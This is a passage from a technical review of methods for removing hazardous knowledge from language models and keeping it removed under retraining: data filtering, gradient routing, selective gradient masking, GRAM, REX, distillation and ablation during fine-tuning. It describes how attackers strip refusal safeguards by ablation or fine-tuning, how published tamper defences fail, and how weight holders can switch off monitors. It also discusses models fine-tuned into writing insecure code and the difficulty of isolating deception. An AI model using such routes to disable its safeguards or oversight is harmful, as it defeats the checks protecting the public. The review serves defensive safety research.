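The choice of benchmark also matters. Ataee and Triantafillou distinguish removing the influence of particular training examples from removing a broad concept. Tests on invented biographies are closer to the first, and WMDP is closer to the second. A method that makes a model forget a few hundred invented facts may therefore fail on hazardous biology, which the model has learned from many sources and connected to much of its other knowledge.

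The follower in a published test may also be weaker than a real adversary. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of defences against retraining. According to the review, developers often reported that their defences resisted thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best defences lasted only several hundred when other researchers tested them.

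## Training models so that harmful computation can be separated

The methods so far start from a trained network in which harmful and useful computation share parts. An engineer who trains the model can influence which parts the two share. Operations researchers study a related problem where someone changes the network before the attack.

### Protecting parts before an attack

In a fortification game, a defender first protects some parts of a network, an attacker removes some of the others, and the defender then makes the best use of what remains. Leitner, Ljubić and colleagues (2021), in *An Exact Method for Fortification Games*, describe uses in power grids, transport and military planning. For maximum flow, the defender solves

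$$\max_{W:\ f(W)\le B_F}\ \ \min_{R\subseteq E\setminus W,\ c(R)\le B}\ \mathrm{maxflow}(G-R),$$

where $W$ is the set of protected edges, $f(W)$ is the cost of protecting them and $B_F$ is the protection budget. The inner part is the ordinary interdiction problem, except that the attacker can't remove anything in $W$.

In the earlier example, $a$, $b$ and $c$ carry 5, 3 and 2 units of traffic into $m$. Their removal costs are 2, 2 and 6, and the removal cost of $m$ is 7. Suppose the defender can protect one node.

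| Attacker's budget | Flow left, nothing protected | Flow left, $a$ protected | Flow left, $m$ protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The best node to protect is $a$ against the weaker attacker and $m$ against the stronger one, so a defender who misjudges the attacker's budget may gain nothing.

Adding a protection stage makes the problem harder. In ordinary interdiction, a proposed removal plan can be checked quickly by computing the flow that remains, so the problem is in NP. Checking a protection plan means showing that every possible attack fails, which requires solving an interdiction problem. Questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every reply, ...?" make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes whose first level is NP. *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy*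 proves that maximum-flow fortification is as hard as any problem on the second level, even if every protection and every removal uses one unit of budget. In a game about viruses, the defender vaccinates some nodes, the attacker infects others, and the defender then quarantines more. This game reaches the third level because the quarantine step is itself hard.

These are again worst-case results. Leitner and colleagues found exact solutions, on networks with up to 330,386 nodes and about 1.2 million edges, for a shortest-path version in which an attack lengthens roads and protecting a road undoes at most the length added to it. Each known attack therefore sets a minimum journey length for any protection plan. Their algorithm picks the best plan against the attacks found so far, computes the worst attack on that plan, adds it to the list and repeats.

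Fortification also applies to safeguards, such as a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Here refusal is the traffic, and the interdictor is whoever wants to remove it. The disjoint-routes floor now helps the defender, so a safeguard that relies on few components is fragile, and redundancy protects it. The routes must be disjoint under every kind of removal the attacker can use, including the removal of directions. The floor does not cover an attacker who retrains the model instead of deleting parts.

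### Giving harmful computation a small cut of its own

For harmful computation, the engineer wants the opposite of fortification. One removal should stop the harmful behaviour, and no useful task should need the removed part. In the worked example, $m$ has a removal cost of 7 because useful work also depends on it. If training had sent the harmful traffic through a separate node with a removal cost of 1, a full cut would have a removal cost of 1.

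The engineer both designs the network and cuts it, so no opponent moves in between. If $\theta_{t,R}$ is the model after training procedure $t$ and removal $R$, the problem is

$$\min_{t,R:\ c(t,R)\le B}\ \ \max_{\varepsilon\in A_T}\ H(\theta_{t,R}+\varepsilon),$$

where $c(t,R)$ now includes any usefulness lost during training, and the follower still chooses the change $\varepsilon$ with a training budget $T$. Flow theory doesn't predict which networks a training procedure will produce, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

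### Filtering the training data

The simplest design keeps harmful routes from forming by leaving the relevant text out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens this way. Their stricter filter dropped the 8 to 9 percent of documents that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from hazardous biology papers. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on such text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, they trained the unfiltered model only until it scored 50 percent on WMDP's biology questions, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a current model.

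Filtering also did not stop models from using hazardous information that the experimenters put in the prompt. In network terms, the follower brings in traffic from outside. Another safeguard helped against this, but no tested defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

A filter can remove whole documents or single tokens from the training data. The difference matters because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2 was trained on English documents but picked up some French from quotations in them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered training data to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. With document filtering, it did only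 as well as one trained with about a 30th. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on biology or other subjects.

Rathi and Radford found that, for medicine, models trained with token filtering generalised better from refusal training than the unfiltered model did. This is evidence against the concern that a model trained without information about a danger might be worse at recognising requests it should refuse.

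### Confining a capability to parts that can be deleted

Filters depend on good labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that one classifier for hazardous biology catches 98 percent of the hazardous content only at 44 percent precision, meaning that more than half of what it flags is harmless.

Gradient routing keeps the harmful text in the training data and controls which parts of the model learn from it. Training normally sends a learning signal backwards through the computational graph, from the loss $L$ to every component. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, put a weight $\alpha$ on each edge for this backward pass:

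$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

Here $u$ ranges over the components that read $v$ directly, and the tildes mark the altered signal. A weight of 1 leaves the signal on an edge unchanged, as in ordinary training, and a weight of 0 blocks it. The weights depend on the training example, so the engineer can make hazardous text update only a chosen region of the model and delete that region later. The method is a kind of network interdiction in which the traffic is the learning signal.

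In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens such as "virus" and "genome" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting the neurons raised the loss more on ordinary text (by 1.94) than on hazardous biology text (by 1.69). They then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary text and tested relearning by training it on two hazardous examples. After that, the loss was still 0.18 higher on hazardous text but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text, a modest separation that appeared only after the repair.

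Shilov and colleagues found a leak in this design. Blocking the signal at a neuron's output still lets hazardous text update the weights that carry this output back to the residual stream, so the block is only a partial cut. Their version, selective gradient masking, computes the whole learning signal and then discards the updates to every parameter outside the dedicated region. It treats three kinds of text differently:

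- Text labelled as harmful passes through the whole model but updates only the dedicated parameters.
- Text labelled as harmless passes through the model with the dedicated parameters set to zero, so the rest learns to manage without them.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole model in the usual way.

Researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and confined its knowledge of biology to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. They deleted these parts, then retrained the model on text that was half biology until it predicted biology as well as a model whose knowledge of biology had never been removed.

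| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The masked model was also slightly worse at general text, which could slow its recovery. When it was compared with filtered models whose training was stopped early to make them equally weak at general text, its recovery matched that of the model trained with the narrower filter. Masking is therefore about as durable as filtering, and the main reason to use it is how it handles bad labels.

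#### What happens to unlabelled text

In the gradient-routing experiments, parts of the network trained on a few labelled examples also learned to handle related material, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. When they routed only the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream, tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension. Once training on the labelled examples has produced a useful feature in the dedicated region, the model also uses that feature on unlabelled examples, which leaves less error for other parts to learn from.

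Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage by training a small model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the model, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let in all of it. Leakage shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but current models are far larger.

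Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a similar design, called GRAM, on models of up to 5 billion parameters. It adds a small MLP module to each layer for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Text on a subject always updates that subject's modules but only sometimes updates the shared parameters. They scored removal by the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss on the removed subject, so a lower score means more thorough removal. With half the labels missing, GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering 0.85. Much of any specialised text is predictable from general knowledge of language, so a score of 0.60 does not necessarily mean that removal was poor.

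With complete labels, training on filtered data and then adding a small set of extra weights for each subject was even simpler and worked about as well as routing. Routing did better when labels were missing or when users needed several subjects at once. Turning on several sets of extra weights together made the model worse, while GRAM's modules could be combined without loss.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

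These designs need a new model, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that already exist. Its method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, which divide each MLP layer into many small networks called experts and use a router to choose a few for each token.

REX finds the experts that the router selects more often for hazardous text than for general text, and adds copies of eight of them to each layer. It then weakens the originals and trains the model so that hazardous text updates only the copies and general text can't use them. Extra loss terms train the router to separate the two kinds of text. Finally, the engineer deletes the copies and applies a light version of RMU to the remaining model.

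On Qwen3.5, a 35-billion-parameter model, deleting the copies lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions only from 83.2 to 62.9 percent. The RMU step lowered it to 32.4 percent. When Jin and colleagues put the copies back into this cleaned model, accuracy returned to 80.8 percent. The copies were therefore enough to restore the knowledge, but much of it had not depended on them, because REX had added a removable route without closing all the old ones. In a control on another model, deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts had almost no effect on the biology score, which shows that the copies held hazardous knowledge in particular.

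They then fine-tuned each version on 250 million tokens of general instructions.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP-Bio before fine-tuning | WMDP-Bio after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| Light RMU only | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| REX, copies deleted before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, copies attached during fine-tuning and then deleted | 32.4% | 42.8% |

The last row is the paper's main result, but it applies to a developer who fine-tunes the model before release. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the copies to absorb what the model relearns, so the third row better represents that follower. Even that result may be optimistic, because the fine-tuning data left out life sciences, which an adversary would include.

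### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it to distinguish a model's behavior from the capabilities that remain in its weights. In the Korean version of their relearning experiment, mentioned earlier, a bilingual model learned to match an English-only model's outputs almost exactly, yet it still recovered Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student that started from random weights and trained on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

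The dormant backup from the earlier proof suggests why. The student learns from the teacher's outputs, so training doesn't push it to reproduce a component that never affects them. Distillation can therefore remove routes that an engineer hasn't found. This is an inference from the theory, since Lee and colleagues measured relearning and did not look for individual backups.

In practice, the teacher is a model that has gone through ordinary unlearning, and the student inherits its faults. On arithmetic, one unlearning method left the model with 80 percent accuracy on the wanted operations and 1.3 percent on the unwanted ones, while RMU left it with 62 percent on the wanted operations and 6.8 percent on the unwanted ones. Distillation made the unlearning more durable in both cases, but it worked less well after RMU.

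Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

$N$ is random noise, and $\beta$ sets its scale. As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the old weights disappear, and both the resistance to relearning and the compute needed for repair increase. At the strongest setting, this method (UNDO) matched the durability of perfect filtering with 60 to 80 percent of the compute needed for retraining.

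### Ablating a concept during fine-tuning

An engineer can also ablate a concept while fine-tuning a model and remove the ablation afterwards. During fine-tuning, the model then has to learn routes that don't use the concept. Nadaf's experiment on emergent misalignment used this method.

*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025), a small study, compares ablation during training with ablation at inference, when the finished model runs. Enkhbayar fine-tuned a model on insecure code labelled with warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The model then wrote insecure code in 76.7 percent of tests, compared with 83.3 percent after training without the warnings and 16.7 percent before fine-tuning. Setting four internal features to zero at inference left the rate at 88 percent, but holding them at zero during fine-tuning brought it to 0 percent.

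Enkhbayar attributes the first result to redundant circuits that compensate for the missing features, but did not test this. The features may instead have been the wrong ones. They were active when the model wrote insecure code, but that doesn't show that they caused it, and the feature Enkhbayar highlights most was not among the four. Multiplying the four features by two or five also had no significant effect. Redundancy explains why removing a feature might have no effect, but it less easily explains why strengthening one would have none, although a rate of 88 percent leaves little room for an increase.

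The doubt is greater because the features came from Gemma-2-2B, while the behavioural tests used Llama-3.2-3B, which has different features. The study also gives no separate rate for the ablated model before ablation, so the 88 percent has no clear baseline.

The fall to 0 percent is also hard to interpret, because there was no comparison run without ablation, and further training alone might have removed the behaviour. A prompt telling the model that its training might be compromised also reduced the rate to zero, so the behaviour can't have been very deeply fixed. Repeating the fine-tuning with no ablation, and again with random features ablated, would show whether the four features mattered. To test for redundancy, an experimenter could ablate the four features at inference and measure whether other features then contribute more. Until someone does this, a wrong choice of features is at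 least as likely an explanation as redundancy.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Training cost | Dependence on labels | Loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | A full run for each version, plus under 1% for the filter | The model learns from whatever the filter misses | None found on unrelated tasks |
| Selective gradient masking | One full run, about 5–6% less efficient | Under 2% leakage with up to 40% of the target text unlabelled | Slightly worse on general text |
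| GRAM | One full run for all versions | Tolerates missing labels better than filtering | Close to filtering |
| REX | Further training of a finished model | Needs a collection of hazardous text | 5.2 points on MMLU for Qwen3.5 |
| UNDO | 60–80% of a full run | Needs labels for 0.01% of the data | About 5% on MMLU for Gemma-2-2B |
| Ablation during fine-tuning | One fine-tuning run | Needs the right features instead of labels | Modest fall on a coding test |

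The UNDO figure for usefulness may be pessimistic, because for that test Lee and colleagues distilled on only 0.015 percent as much text as the original training used.

The table omits resistance to relearning because the tests differ too much for their results to be ranked. Roland and colleagues gave the follower about half a million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues gave up to 300 million. Within individual studies, methods that kept routes from forming or started from fresh weights resisted relearning for longer than ordinary unlearning did. Glarou and Jaggi's suppression method lasted longer than filtering.

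Filtering is probably the best choice for a developer who is training one new model and has reliable labels. Routing is more attractive when labels are poor or when different users need different versions. For a finished model, there is better evidence for distillation than for REX against a follower who retrains, but distillation takes much more compute.

### Knowledge that cannot be separated

All these methods assume that harmful and useful computation can use different parts. Cloud and colleagues themselves raise the objection that much of what someone needs to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. A model might work out the dangerous part from harmless sources, and a filter broad enough to prevent this would make the model useless for biology.

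The objection is decisive if a useful task needs every component of one of the harmful routes, because any full cut then damages that task. Suppose a dangerous procedure requires two facts that chemists use every day and a general ability to combine facts. Deleting any of the three would stop the procedure but also destroy something useful. Better training can't help if there is no specifically harmful component to isolate.

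The experiments suggest that many subjects are partly separable. Rathi and Radford removed most medical ability without a noticeable loss in biology. But when Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology, 57 to 75 percent of the fall in MMLU score came from biology and health subjects, which make up 15 percent of the test. Most of the damage was therefore to related knowledge, as we would expect if the objection is right.

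Cloud and colleagues reply that routing can be useful despite this trade-off, as long as it loses less of the model's useful knowledge for the same reduction in harm. Another reply is that the removable part can be kept for people with a legitimate need. GRAM's four modules give 16 possible versions of one model, so a vaccine laboratory could use the virology module while the public version leaves it out. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may still be impossible where the capabilities overlap substantially. Access control also doesn't help members of the public who need the overlapping knowledge.

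The developer could also leave the harmful part in place and monitor when it becomes active. This avoids the loss of usefulness, but it works only while the developer controls the model, since anyone who has the weights can switch the monitor off.

Tendencies such as deception are harder to separate because they don't come with a body of text to label. In the closest test, a toy one, Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a grid with two kinds of target, one wanted and one unwanted, and routed what it learned about each kind to a separate module. With 5 percent of the targets labelled, using only the module for the wanted kind worked about as well as other training methods with six times as many labels. The two behaviours were designed to be easy to tell apart, which may not be true of honesty and deception in a language model.
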